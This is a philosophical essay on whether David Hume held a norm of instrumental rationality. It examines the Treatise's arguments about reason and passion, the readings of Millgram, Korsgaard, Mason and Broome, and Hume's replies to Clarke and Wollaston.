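# Whether Hume held any norm of instrumental rationality

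## What would it be for Hume to hold a norm of instrumental rationality?

Philosophers usually attribute instrumentalism to David Hume. On this view, desire sets a person's ends, and reason works out how to reach them. Reason cannot show that one end is more worth having than another, but a person who has an end and will not take the means to it is irrational. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, thought instrumentalism the nearest thing to a received view of practical reason, but argued that Hume did not hold it. Christine Korsgaard and Jean Hampton reached the same conclusion with different arguments. All three find premises in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that rule out any requirement of reason on action, including the requirement to take the means to one's ends. Other readers argue that Hume was an instrumentalist, or look for his standards of conduct in his theory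 of character.

The dispute turns on a few paragraphs of the *Treatise*, and also on what a requirement of reason is.

### The norm and an example

The instrumental norm requires a person to take the means they believe necessary to their end, or else give up the end. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to quit smoking. It would be rational for that person to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no means to quitting at all.

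The words "or else give up the end" matter because, as Way points out, some ends are wicked or crazy, and nobody ought to take the means to those. Any sensible norm would let a would-be poisoner comply by abandoning the murder as well as by buying the poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* accordingly separates the question of what a person ought to intend from the question of whether that person's attitudes cohere. The instrumental norm, as defined here, concerns coherence. A person can also escape incoherence by ceasing to believe that the means is necessary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists beside the other two ways. Some philosophers object to treating all three as on a par.

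Brunero notes that the contemporary form of the requirement applies once a person intends an end, and that it covers only means the person believes necessary. This makes it somewhat hard to ask whether Hume held such a requirement, because he writes mostly of desires and other passions. People want many things they never set out to get, usually because they want something else more, and that isn't irrational. A useful example therefore has to exclude any stronger competing desire.

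A man wants his tooth saved and believes that only the dentist can save it. He has no competing desire, such as to avoid the drill, keep the money or be somewhere else, but he still does not go to the dentist.

In the example, he has the end and the belief but does nothing. He doesn't dread the drill, so he isn't staying at home because of a stronger desire. He also doesn't think that oil of cloves would cure him, so he isn't staying there because of a mistake about medicine.

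Discussions of Hume often conflate three claims about a man who stays at home instead of taking the means to his end. The first is the psychological claim that people tend to take the means to their ends. If that is all that is meant, the man is an exception to a generalization but has violated no norm. The second is that he is at fault, which requires a standard that applies to him even while he fails to meet it. The third and most demanding is that his fault is one of reason, like believing a contradiction, except that the defect lies in what he does or intends rather than in what he believes. Only this third claim gives a norm of practical reason. One can accept the second and reject the third, for instance by calling the man feckless without finding fault with his reason.

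Evidence that Hume believed in means-end reasoning does not show that he held the instrumental norm. Means-end reasoning is working out what would bring about an end, and it yields a belief about causes. The man with the bad tooth has already done this correctly. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, proposes a criterion that captures what is still missing: thinking counts as practical reasoning only if it can be defective in a specifically practical way. Mason also describes a much wider sense of "practical reason", the capacity to reflect on how to direct one's intentions and to guide them accordingly. Denying that human beings have this capacity would mean denying that they direct themselves at all. It would be surprising if Hume had meant anything so radical, and the dispute over him is about the narrower matter of norms.

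### Hume's terms

Hume calls everything present to the mind a perception, and he divides perceptions into impressions and ideas. Impressions are what a person senses or feels at first hand, such as a toothache or a fit of anger. Ideas are copies that the mind uses when it remembers, imagines or judges. For Hume, truth and falsity consist in the agreement or disagreement of these copies with what they represent, either the real relations of ideas or matters of fact.

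Hume classes the passions (desires, aversions and emotions) as impressions. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he lists desire and aversion, grief and joy, and hope and fear as impressions that arise immediately from pain or pleasure. He also defines the will as an impression, the one we feel when we knowingly act, though he does not count it strictly as a passion. So the man's belief about the dentist is an idea and may be false, but his wish to keep the tooth is an impression and cannot be false. The same would be true of his resolve to go, if he had one.

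For Hume, reason in the strict sense is the discovery of truth or falsehood, by demonstration or from experience. Demonstration covers mathematics and other relations among ideas, while we learn from experience what causes what. Hume illustrates how the two combine with a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone to find out what sum will pay his debt. The arithmetic affects what the merchant does only through his judgment about which sum will have that effect.

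In the *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), Hume contrasts reason "in a strict sense" with what people commonly call reason, which he takes to be a calm passion with a distant view of its object. When we say that a man is diligent in his profession "from reason", we mean that he has a calm desire for riches. So when Hume calls conduct reasonable or unreasonable, the reader has to ask which sense he is using. In the popular sense, he could call the man with the bad tooth unreasonable and mean only that some calm passion is weak in him.

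### Clarke and Wollaston

Hume did not invent the strict sense of "reason" for his own purposes. Mason argues that Hume's remarks on reason and action are best read as replies to two English moralists, Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston, who held that reason by itself distinguishes right from wrong.

Samuel Clarke's account of fit action has the structure of a norm of practical reason, a standard that a person can recognize by reason and still break in action. Clarke gave the Boyle lectures, a series meant to promote natural religion, in 1704 and 1705, and published the second set in 1706, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke*. He sets out the core of his position in his opening argument, which the Christian Classics Ethereal Library reproduces as *Proposition I*. Clarke holds that things stand in eternal and necessary relations to one another, and that these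 relations make some actions fit and others unfit, as plainly as one magnitude is greater than another. Reason discerns which actions are fit. He thinks a man who refuses to deal equitably with others contradicts himself just as he would if he said that two numbers were both equal and unequal. But Clarke admits that while nobody can help assenting to a plain speculative truth, a person can see what is fit and, by the liberty of the will, not do it, even though he ought to.

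Clarke even has something close to the instrumental norm. He argues that a man who acknowledges duties but takes no care to stay fit to perform them is ridiculous, and compares him to a man who undertakes one thing while obstinately omitting something necessary for it. He sets this omission beside affirming a statement while denying something it entails. He offers no argument for the comparison, presumably because he thought nobody would dispute it. Hume therefore had before him, in a leading opponent's work, the thought that willing an end and omitting the means is an absurdity akin to contradiction.

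Wollaston went further in treating action like belief. Tilley (2012), in *Wollaston's Early Critics*, reduces the theory of *The Religion of Nature Delineated* (1722) to three theses: actions signify propositions, as sentences do; an act is wrong if and only if it signifies a falsehood; and how wrong it is depends on the number and importance of the truths it denies. In the book's opening section, *Of Moral Good and Evil* (Standard Ebooks), Wollaston gives the example of a body of soldiers who fire on another body and so declare them to be enemies. If the others are friends, the declaration is false. For Wollaston, opposing truth violates reason, so every wrong act breaks what he calls the law of reason.

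Wollaston also discusses people who neglect means. He writes that nature and truth require us to aim at certain ends, such as our own happiness, and that willingly neglecting the means to such an end is the same as not proposing it. This is narrower than the instrumental norm, because it covers only ends that we are bound to have. Clarke's man has undertaken the thing and is in conflict with himself, whereas Wollaston's might as well not have had the end, and he offends against the truth that required it of him.

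Hume was not quite fair to Wollaston. In a long note, he takes Wollaston's theory to be that an act is wrong because it tends to produce false beliefs in onlookers, and he points out that an adulterer would then do nothing wrong if he closed the shutters. Tilley finds that Wollaston meant that the act itself signifies a falsehood, whether or not anyone is watching, and adds that earlier critics had already damaged the theory more than Hume did. But the misreading does not affect the argument that bears on instrumental rationality, in which Hume denies that actions represent anything.

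### Three passages

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason alone can neither produce an action nor prevent one. He then writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and that its only role is to serve and obey them (*Treatise* 2.3.3.4).

Instrumentalists have taken Hume's sentence about reason being the slave of the passions as their motto, reading it to mean that reason finds out how to satisfy desires. The image fits their view less well than it seems to. Under an instrumental norm, the servant's reports bind the master, so a man who learns that only the dentist can help him must either go or stop wanting that help. But a slave, as Millgram remarks in reconstructing Hume's argument, does not issue commands. Still, the metaphor is only weak evidence for or against the instrumentalist reading.

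Hume says at 2.3.3.5 that a passion is "an original existence" and not a copy of anything. When he is angry, his anger no more refers to another object than does his being thirsty or more than five feet tall. So a passion cannot contradict truth. At 2.3.3.6, however, Hume allows that a passion may be called unreasonable in two senses. In the first, a passion such as hope or fear rests on a false supposition that something exists. In the second, we act on a passion and choose means insufficient for the end because we have deceived ourselves "in our judgment of causes and effects".

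A man who fears a tooth abscess he does not have is unreasonable in the sense that concerns existence, and a man who relies on oil of cloves for a toothache that only a dentist can treat is unreasonable in the sense that concerns means. Both hold a false belief. Hume then withdraws his concession that such passions are unreasonable. He concludes that a passion must be accompanied by a false judgment to be unreasonable, and "even then 'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable ...". The first man's error is believing that he has an abscess, and the second man's is believing that oil of cloves will work. Neither the fear nor the desire to use the cloves is a further error.

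The man in the original example has no false belief, but an instrumentalist might reply that staying at home is itself a "means insufficient" for saving a tooth. When Hume restates his conclusion at the start of 2.3.3.7, he speaks of a passion that chooses insufficient means and omits the words about self-deception. Taken alone, the phrase might seem to cover a man who knows he is doing too little. But the sentence immediately before it makes a false judgment necessary for any charge of unreasonableness, so the shorter wording looks like an abbreviation.

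The rest of 2.3.3.7 gives the best textual support for reading Hume as an instrumentalist. Once we see that a supposition is false or a means insufficient, Hume writes, our passions yield to reason "without any opposition". If he longs for a fruit and someone convinces him that it tastes bad, the longing ceases. He wills certain actions only as causes of something he wants, and when he finds that they are not its causes, they "must become indifferent" to him. That "must" could express a requirement, but the neighboring sentences all report what happens in people, and it is natural to read this one the same way. The passage also describes a corrected belief removing a desire, which is different from the case of a man who has the right belief and acquires no desire to act on it. The nearest text for his case is 2.3.3.3, where Hume says that our aversions and propensities extend to the causes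 and effects of their objects, as reason and experience point these out. This is also a psychological claim, which gives grounds for expecting the man to act but does not explain what is wrong with him if he doesn't.

In the third book, Hume extends the argument from passions to conduct. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (3.1.1.9), he defines reason as "the discovery of truth or falshood." He argues that passions, volitions and actions are "original facts and realities, compleat in themselves", and refer to nothing beyond themselves. They therefore cannot be true or false, so they can be neither contrary to reason nor in conformity with it. This directly answers Wollaston. If the argument succeeds, it also defeats Clarke's comparison between neglecting a necessary means and contradicting oneself, because someone who neglects the means has not asserted anything.

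Hume counts two possible errors. He may see a fruit at a distance and wrongly think it delicious, or he may choose the wrong means of reaching it, and he adds, "nor is there any third one". Knowing the means and not taking it would be an obvious third candidate, but he does not include it. However, Hume is asking whether mistakes of reason could be the source of immorality, and he has already defined reason as the discovery of truth. Under that definition, only false judgments could appear on the list.

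Hume still allows that actions can be criticized. He writes that they "may be laudable or blameable", though never reasonable or unreasonable (3.1.1.10). He traces blame to feeling rather than reason, holding in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* that moral distinctions are more properly felt than judged. On this account, we can find fault with the man at home without finding fault with his reason.

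### Three readings and one label

On the skeptical reading, Hume denies that any action or passion can itself be rational or irrational, even as a means to an end. On the instrumentalist reading, he accepts some form of practical reasoning from ends to means. On the virtue reading, he treats failure to take the means to one's ends as a fault of character, not of reason.

All three readings are compatible with Hume's psychology. They differ on what, if anything, Hume could add to it about a man who does not do what people generally do. The skeptical and virtue readings can agree that such a man has not offended against reason in the strict sense, and a reader could hold both. This is easy to miss because skeptical readers do not always distinguish the charge of fault from the charge of irrationality. Kong (2013), in *Hume and Practical Reason*, quotes Hampton as saying that on Hume's view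 someone with no desire to take the means "does nothing wrong" in failing to achieve his ends. Hampton explains that such a person violates no rational standard. But that would show he does nothing wrong only if rational standards were the only ones he could violate, and Hume's remark about laudable and blameable actions suggests otherwise.

Kong's own interpretation does not fit neatly under any of the three. Kong ties Hume's practical reason to settled character, as the virtue reading does, but still counts it as practical reason. Mason likewise recommends starting from the practical thought of virtuous agents. These differences rest on a question about how far Hume's denial extends. If his argument is sound, he showed that actions cannot offend against a faculty whose only function is to find truths. That was the right conclusion to establish against his rationalist opponents, who conceived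 of reason in that way. Whether it leaves room for a requirement of reason of some other kind depends on whether Hume thought there could be one.

The label "Humean" makes all this harder to see. Millgram observes that in writing on practical reason it is a synonym for "instrumentalist". He cites Michael Smith's article "The Humean Theory of Motivation", which defends the view without discussing Hume. The association is fairly recent, since Aurel Kolnai attributed instrumentalism to Aristotle when he criticized it some decades ago. Millgram thinks the name does harm in two ways. It gives instrumentalism the prestige of a great philosopher and the apparent support of his arguments, so people feel less need to find their own. It also leads readers to assume they know what Hume thought before they have checked.

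Mason adds that philosophers who call themselves Humeans disagree a good deal among themselves. One of them, Donald Hubin, says that Humean theories of practical rationality are not Hume's, since Hume seems to have had no such theory. The word "Humean" is best kept for later theories that derive reasons for action from desires, whether or not Hume held them.

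## Do the Treatise's arguments about reason rule out all practical reasoning?

Hume gives one argument before and one after his statement that reason is the slave of the passions. Millgram uses these arguments to work out what the statement means. Hume presents it as their conclusion, so if the arguments are valid, it means whatever follows from their premises. On an instrumentalist reading, it means that all practical reasoning is reasoning from ends to means. Millgram thinks the premises lead to a more drastic conclusion, that there is no practical reasoning at all.

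### The influence argument

The argument that leads up to the slave sentence is about what reason can bring about. In Millgram's reconstruction it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. All reasoning is either demonstrative, as in mathematics, or probable, meaning reasoning from experience about matters of fact.
2. Demonstrative reasoning by itself never produces a practical conclusion, such as a desire or an intention.
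3. Probable reasoning never produces one either, with or without the help of demonstration.
4. So reasoning never produces a practical conclusion.

Hume defends the second premise by saying that demonstration belongs to the world of ideas and the will to the world of realities. Arithmetic helps an engineer, or a merchant doing his accounts, only by improving his judgment about causes. For the third premise, Hume relies on his claim that desires and aversions spread from their objects to the causes and effects of those objects. We use reason to discover these causes and effects, but if we cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one produces the other would not move us. He concludes that the impulse "arises not from reason, but is only directed by it."

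Hume then argues that reason can't stop an action either. He says that only a contrary impulse could hold back a passion. If reason could supply such an impulse, it could also move the will when nothing opposed it, and he has just argued that it can't.

The phrase "practical conclusion" is Millgram's, whereas Hume writes of producing actions and volitions, which is a claim about causes. A requirement can apply to people even when it fails to move them, as Clarke had said of those who see what is fit and do otherwise. So the claim that reason never moves anyone does not by itself show that reason requires nothing.

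Hume partly closes this gap in Book 3 of the *Treatise*, where he writes that reason can never "immediately prevent or produce any action by contradicting or approving of it". He is thus denying a particular kind of influence, in which a person is moved because reason approves of or contradicts the action. If reason cannot approve of or contradict actions, it cannot have this influence. But the argument after the slave sentence is the one meant to establish that reason cannot do so, and the influence argument therefore depends on it to reach a conclusion about norms.

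### The representation argument

The argument that follows the slave sentence, in Millgram's version, runs:

1. A passion is an "original existence", which means that it represents nothing.
2. Only what represents something can be true or false.
3. Reason is concerned only with truth and falsity.
4. So reason can neither oppose a passion nor endorse one.

In Book 2, Hume argues only that desires cannot be contrary to reason. Millgram adds that reason cannot endorse them either, which is fair, because Hume also rules out conformity to reason when he repeats the argument in Book 3. An instrumentalist needs reason to endorse at least the desire for the means to something one already wants, but Hume's argument makes no exception for that desire. On his account, the wish to see a dentist in order to keep a tooth represents nothing, and neither does the wish to keep the tooth.

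Millgram illustrates the result by adapting Hume's example of the fruit. He wants a persimmon because he expects it to taste delicious. When he realizes that it is unripe and will taste chalky, he stops wanting it. If he thinks the corner market sells persimmons, he will probably want to go there, but that desire fades when he discovers that the market has no ripe ones. Hume can explain these changes by saying that people are built so that their desires change with their beliefs about causes. Millgram adds that evolution would favor creatures built that way.

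Millgram then supposes that the desires don't change. In one case, he knows that the persimmon is unripe and still wants to eat it. In another, he remembers that the market has none and still intends to go. In a third, he wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desire, but forms no desire or intention to fetch it. If Hume's argument is sound, Millgram isn't irrational in any of these cases. Responding to information about means is a feature of human psychology, and someone who lacks it is unusual but has made no mistake.

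The refrigerator case has the same structure as the case of the man with the bad tooth. The market case is closer to ordinary life than it looks. As Millgram notes, Hume thought that a person already on the way might well keep going after learning that the trip was useless. Hume therefore knew of exceptions to his remark that a useless means "must become indifferent" to us.

### "Reason alone" and "practical"

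Defenders of the instrumentalist reading often stress the word "alone" in Hume's claim that reason alone never produces an action. The word seems to leave room for reason and desire to produce an action together, which might count as instrumental reasoning. Millgram thinks this is confused. For an instrumentalist, a desire is a premise of practical reasoning, along with a belief about means. But nearly all reasoning needs premises. If needing a premise meant that reason was not working alone, then reason would not work alone even when we reason about the weather, and Hume's claim would tell us nothing about action in particular. Millgram takes Hume to mean that reasoning ends when it reaches a judgment, and that a passion must then combine with the judgment before anyone acts, without any further reasoning.

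This answer is too quick, because the word "alone" is compatible with either reading. Hume's opponents held that reason could direct the will without help from any passion, so an instrumentalist would have had good reason to say "alone" to tell them that practical reasoning, unlike other reasoning, always needs a passion among its premises. The representation argument is better evidence against the instrumentalist reading, because reason, as Hume defines it, could not use a state that can't be true or false as a premise or a conclusion.

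Wayne Waxman and Justin Broackes asked Millgram why reasoning should not be called practical whenever it helps to cause an intention. Hume certainly thinks that some reasoning does. In Book 3, he allows that reason may be the "mediate cause" of an action, by prompting or directing a passion. Elizabeth Radcliffe's case for an instrumentalist Hume, as Mason reports it, relies on this broader use of "practical". Radcliffe concedes that reason alone is impotent, and looks for reasoning whose conclusion precedes an action and can be causally connected to it. In her example, someone believes, because of a moral feeling, that she ought to avoid cruelty. She works out that avoiding cruelty means not talking about her success in front of a certain friend, and concludes that she ought not to talk about it.

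Millgram replies that Hume would not be an instrumentalist in this sense either. Hume would have to hold that only means-end reasoning affects what people do, but he holds that other kinds do too. In sympathy, for instance, we infer what another person is feeling and come to feel something similar, without working out the means to anything. Millgram adds that any reasoning could influence someone's action, so on the broad use of "practical" all reasoning would be practical and the word would mark no distinction. He would rather keep the word for the claim that logical standards govern our motives as they govern our thoughts, a claim he thinks Hume rejects.

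Much of this disagreement is verbal. Mason points out that, on Radcliffe's reading, the woman who reaches her conclusion and boasts anyway is less than virtuous but not irrational. Radcliffe can therefore call Hume an "instrumentalist" and still agree with Millgram that Hume had no norm of reason requiring people to take the means to their ends.

### Why Hume accepted the premises

Even if Hume's arguments are valid, they have little force against people who have no reason to grant their premises. Someone who believes in practical reasoning will say that it is a third kind of reasoning, alongside demonstrative and probable reasoning, and that reason does more than discover truths. They may also doubt Hume's claim that passions represent nothing, since fear seems both to be about a danger and to make us run from it. Millgram concedes that the premises beg the question, and asks why Hume found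 them obvious.

Readers usually answer by pointing to Hume's psychology, the theory of impressions and ideas. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, objects that this explains one strange doctrine by another that is just as strange. He looks instead to Hume's view of what makes a thought a thought about something, which he calls the causal resemblance theory. On this theory, an idea is about whatever it both derives from and resembles. A person's idea of a golden mountain derives from ideas of gold and of mountains, which copy earlier impressions of each. The theory requires resemblance as well as causation because an idea has many causes that it isn't about. An idea is therefore something like a picture, or like a remembered sound or taste.

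The difficulty is that we can have the same picture in mind when we imagine a golden mountain, believe that there is one, or want one. All of the idea's pictorial features go into depicting its object, so none is left to mark it as a belief. As Millgram puts it, writing "belief" across the top of a mental landscape would only give us a landscape with skywriting. Hume's solution in Book 1 is vivacity, the force or liveliness with which a perception strikes the mind. He holds there that we can vary the idea of a particular object only by making it more or less vivid, and that any other change makes it an idea of something else. Millgram arranges Hume's mental states on a single scale of vivacity, with impressions at the top, followed by memories, beliefs, judgments of probability, the near-beliefs that poetry gives us, and finally mere imaginings.

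Desire does not fit anywhere on the scale of vivacity. If it were more vivid than belief, we could turn a belief into a desire by finding more evidence for the belief. If it fell between imagining and belief, a belief would become a desire as it weakened, and a desire would become a belief as it grew stronger. Daydreams and wishful thinking sometimes look like this, but desires in general do not. So if representations of the same thing can differ only in vivacity, desires are not representations.

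Passions can then differ in how they feel, because they have no pictorial content that such a difference could change. On Millgram's reading, even the object of a passion is only an idea that the passion directs our attention to. Pride causes us to think of ourselves, but that thought is not part of the pride.

Against this background, the premises of both arguments seem natural. If thinking consists in handling something like pictures, reasoning can either compare what they depict or trace causal connections among the things depicted. The first is Hume's demonstrative reasoning and the second is his probable reasoning. A passion has no such content, so reasoning has nothing to work on. Hume's conclusion is so sweeping because this lack of content keeps reason from judging not only our ends but also our desires for the means.

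Someone might grant that reason can't produce a desire but still hold that it can establish a belief that requires action, such as the belief that one ought to take the means. Millgram (1997) finds an answer to this in the later part of Hume's discussion of moral rationalism. On his reading, a picture of an action's being appropriate could only show someone performing the action. A demonstration that people ought not to murder their fathers would therefore conclude that they do not murder them, which nobody can prove by comparing ideas. Although Hume discusses moral examples, Millgram thinks the point covers every "ought", including prudential ones. If so, reasoning could only picture the man with the bad tooth going to the dentist, not establish that he ought to go.

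This explanation has less textual support than Millgram's reconstruction of the arguments. Millgram cites no passage in which Hume asks where desire would fall on the scale of vivacity. Hume also had a more direct way to reach his premise, since he classes passions as impressions, and in his system ideas, not impressions, are copies. Millgram would answer that this classification itself needs explaining. His account shows how someone could have found the classification compulsory, but it remains a conjecture about why Hume held a premise that he simply asserts.

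### Is the view too implausible to be Hume's?

Nicholas Sturgeon, in an unpublished 1990 paper that Millgram quotes, found three models of practical reasoning in the *Treatise*, including the strict view that no action is unreasonable. Sturgeon thought this view "not worth taking seriously", and he respected Hume's intellect too much to believe that Hume had taken it seriously. Annette Baier called the paragraph on original existences "very silly". She pointed out that Hume elsewhere writes as if passions had objects, insists that beliefs influence passions, and left the paragraph out of his later *Enquiry*.

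Millgram replies to Baier that beliefs can cause a passion without making it answerable to reason, and that Hume describes the objects of passions in causal terms. He also points out that the supposed lapse occurs twice, since Hume repeats the argument almost word for word some forty pages later. The context of the repetition strengthens this reply. At the start of Book 3, Hume says it would be tedious to repeat all his proofs that reason is inert, so he recalls only one, the representation argument, and tries to make it "still more conclusive". He would hardly have chosen it to open his case against moral rationalism if he did not take it seriously.

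Millgram replies to Sturgeon that the principle of charity has two versions. Millgram assumes that Hume argued tightly, whereas Sturgeon assumes that Hume's conclusions were plausible. Millgram says that interpreters who make Sturgeon's assumption will tend to filter out the views least like their own, which are often the ones they could learn most from. He also finds skepticism about practical reasoning less absurd than Sturgeon did. He regards it as the null hypothesis that any theory of practical reason has to defeat, and says that most people have had bleak mornings when reasoning about what to do seemed to be empty posturing.

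Millgram has the stronger textual case. Sturgeon may have found the strict view implausible partly because he took it to mean more than it does. The view is that no action is contrary to a faculty that discovers truths, which is much easier to believe than the claim that nobody who neglects the means to an end can be criticized for it.

### Did Hume change his mind?

If Hume denied that passions represent because representations could differ only in vivacity, then giving up that claim about vivacity should have affected that denial. He did give it up. In the *Appendix* he added to the *Treatise*, Hume admits he was wrong to say that two ideas of the same object can differ only in force and vivacity. He now thinks there are other differences, and that it would have been nearer the truth to say that such ideas differ in their feeling.

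Millgram connects this correction with Hume's later moral philosophy. The *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), usually called the second *Enquiry*, has no successor to the arguments that Millgram traces to the theory of vivacity, and its first appendix contains an argument with what he calls a distinctly instrumentalist cast. He suggests that Hume may have become able to admit instrumental patterns of reasoning once he had a more flexible view of ideas. He takes the disappearance of the old arguments as strong circumstantial evidence that they depended on the old view of vivacity.

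The *Appendix* to the *Treatise* gives little support to the idea that Hume had changed his mind about desire. His correction there about vivacity concerns ideas. It would apply to desires only if they were ideas with a special feeling, and Hume shows no sign of thinking that they are. Earlier in the *Appendix*, he considers whether belief might be a separate impression that accompanies a conception, as desire accompanies the thought of something good or pleasant. He rejects this account of belief but takes it for granted for desire. He also writes in the *Appendix* that everyone has always allowed reasoning to be an operation on ideas, and that nothing but ideas ever enters into our conclusions. If so, reasoning can't conclude in a desire.

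This supports Millgram's interpretation of Hume's conclusion but undermines his explanation of how Hume reached it. Hume still separated desire from ideas after giving up the claim that had supposedly forced him to.

The argument in the second *Enquiry* that looks instrumentalist is in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, where Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. He may also say that he needs his health for his work, that he works for money, and that money is an instrument of pleasure. Hume concludes that the chain of ends must stop somewhere, because it is impossible that "one thing can always be a reason, why another is desired".

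This implies that one thing can sometimes be a reason why another is desired, and that this may be because the second is a means to the first. That supports instrumental reasons more than anything in the slave passage does. But Hume is explaining why the man desires what he does, and the man actually has every desire in the chain. Hume doesn't discuss a man who wants health and knows that only exercise will preserve it, but doesn't exercise. A person can give health as his reason for exercising even if not exercising would not have been contrary to reason.

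The rest of the appendix reads like the *Treatise*. Hume still holds that reason judges only of matters of fact or of relations, the division that opens the influence argument. Immediately after the chain of ends, he says that reason is "cool and disengaged", is no motive to action, and only directs an impulse received from appetite or inclination. He no longer claims that passions are original existences. Some suggest that he left this out to make his views more popular, but Millgram answers that the appendix is otherwise as radical as the *Treatise*. Millgram admits that his own suggestion doesn't explain how the argument about ends is compatible with the four that precede it. That difficulty disappears if Hume never meant the chain of ends to introduce a requirement of reason. He seems to have become willing to speak of instrumental reasons for desires, but there is no evidence that he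 came to think anyone irrational for ignoring them.

### Can the arguments do without Hume's theory of ideas?

Philosophers today do not think that ideas represent things by resembling them, and they generally suppose that desires have content, just as beliefs do. Millgram concludes that later instrumentalists can't borrow Hume's arguments, even with small changes. Mintoff (1998), in *Hume and instrumental reason*, agrees with Millgram that the arguments rule out all practical reason and that they appear to rest on assumptions about reason that a modern instrumentalist might reject. But Mintoff argues that they can be recast using assumptions central to the modern instrumentalist's own conception of reason. If Mintoff is right, instrumentalists can't escape Hume's conclusion by pointing out that Hume's theory of ideas is obsolete.

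An instrumentalist's reason for denying that reason can criticize ultimate ends may also rule out criticizing someone who doesn't desire the means to their ends. Suppose the instrumentalist says that reason can't criticize ultimate ends because desires, unlike beliefs, can't be correct or incorrect. A desire for the means is also a desire, so reason can't criticize a person for lacking it either. The instrumentalist can answer that the fault lies in a combination of attitudes, none of which is faulty alone, just as two beliefs can be inconsistent when neither is faulty alone. But then the instrumentalist must explain what inconsistency is when one of the attitudes is not a belief.

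John Broome offers such an account. Mason quotes him as saying that Hume's argument against practical reasoning wrongly assumes that reason is the discovery of truth or falsehood. In *Practical reasoning* (2002), Broome holds that reasoning can conclude in an intention, and that it does so correctly when the contents of the attitudes involved form a valid inference. In the persimmon example, the contents would be: I shall eat the persimmon; I shall eat it only if I fetch it from the refrigerator; so I shall fetch it. Someone who believed the first two statements could validly infer the third as a prediction. In practical reasoning, the person intends the first, believes the second, and comes to intend the third. The logic is the same in both cases. Only the attitudes differ, because intending a content means setting out to make it true rather than taking it to be true, as a believer does.

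This shows how reasoning could have a standard of correctness without being the discovery of a truth. In *Practical reason*, Broome accordingly counts it as irrational to intend an end without intending an act that one believes is a necessary means to it. On his account, the man who leaves the persimmon on the refrigerator is irrational if he intends to eat it. The case is less clear if he merely wants it, which is how Millgram describes him.

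However, Broome's diagnosis is incomplete. Practical reasoning, as he describes it, requires intentions that have contents, but Hume says that volitions, like passions, refer to nothing beyond themselves. If so, an intention would have no content to contribute to an inference, however broadly we defined reason. Getting from Hume's position to Broome's therefore requires giving up the first premise of the representation argument as well as the third. Contemporary philosophers will readily give up the first, but Hume would have had to change his view of the mind as well as his definition of "reason".

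### From "not contrary to reason" to "no reason"

Millgram says that if Hume's premises are all true, the man who doesn't fetch the persimmon can shrug off our criticism, because nothing we say to him amounts to a reason to do or want anything, "since nothing could count as such a reason". This conclusion is stronger than the claim that he isn't irrational, and Hume's two arguments don't establish it.

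Broome, in *'Reason'*, distinguishes two senses of "reason" that philosophers often confuse. When Hume says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, "reason" means rationality, a property that people can have. When we say that a person *has no reason* not to prefer it, we are talking about a normative relation between the person and the preference. Hume argued for a claim about rationality. To conclude from this that nobody has a reason to do anything, one would need to add that all reasons for action come from the faculty that discovers truth, and Hume gives no argument for that.

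The same gap affects norms in general. Even if no norm for action comes from reason, there could still be norms for action unless every norm must come from reason. Clarke and Wollaston would have accepted that condition, but Hume rejected it because he based praise and blame on feeling. Millgram himself admires Hume for rebuilding moral life out of feeling, without practical reasoning. Anyone who credits Hume with this can't also hold that the skeptical arguments leave every action beyond criticism. At most, the arguments show that criticism of the man with the persimmon could not be criticism of his reasoning.

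Hume's vocabulary fits this limited result. He says it is improper to call mistaken actions unreasonable, but in the same paragraph he describes a person who chooses the wrong measures and sets back his own project "by his foolish conduct". He immediately excuses this person as more to be pitied than blamed, because the error is an involuntary mistake of fact. That excuse would not cover someone who knew the facts and still chose the wrong measures.

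## Could one of Hume's agents fail to take the means to an end?

Hume says that people often knowingly act against their interest. But he never describes anyone quite like the man with the bad tooth, who has an end and the right belief about the means but does nothing. Mason reports that Korsgaard finds no case in Hume of people who, without making any mistake, "fail or decline to take the means to their own acknowledg'd ends". Korsgaard thinks Hume's view of what it is to have an end makes such a case impossible.

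Millgram also arrives at the skeptical reading, but for different reasons than Korsgaard. He thinks Hume can describe a man who wants a persimmon but leaves it on the refrigerator, and that Hume denies only that the man has reasoned badly, whereas Korsgaard thinks Hume can't describe such a man at all. Earlier, in the 1980s, she treated Hume as an instrumentalist and asked why he thought that reason alone could not move anyone.

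### What reason requires and whether it moves us

Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, distinguished content skepticism, which is doubt about what reason requires, from motivational skepticism, which is doubt about whether reason moves us. A content skeptic denies that principles of reason can by themselves settle what anyone should do. The usual target is Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids acting on a principle that one could not will as a law for everyone. A motivational skeptic can accept any account of what reason requires and still hold that nobody acts on it without the help of a desire.

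Hume looks like a motivational skeptic, since he argues that reason alone can't produce an action. Korsgaard claims that he isn't entitled to this conclusion until he has established what reasoning can be about. Her reconstruction of the influence argument, which Mason sets out, has much the same steps as Millgram's. The conclusion follows only if the two kinds of reasoning in the opening premise cover everything that reasoning can be about. If reason can also establish that an action is required, Hume hasn't considered whether establishing this could move anyone.

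Clarke expected some people to see what is fit and not do it, so Hume could not refute him by pointing to such people. Korsgaard allows for them in her internalism requirement, on which a reason for action "must be capable of motivating rational persons". If a consideration does not motivate someone, it may not be a reason, or he may not be fully rational at that moment. Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, quotes her list of things that can keep a person from taking the means to an end: "rage, passion, depression, distraction, grief, physical or mental illness". To know whether the consideration is not a reason or the person is not fully rational, we first have to know what reason requires.

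Bernard Williams, a modern Humean whom Korsgaard criticizes in the same paper, found this easy to accept. He holds that a person has a reason to act only if it connects with motives they already have. Williams says that if every rational deliberator were committed to morality, that commitment would be among everyone's motives, but somebody would have to argue that every rational deliberator is. Mason takes Williams's answer to confirm Korsgaard's diagnosis. Williams and Korsgaard disagree about what practical reason contains, and facts about motivation won't settle the matter.

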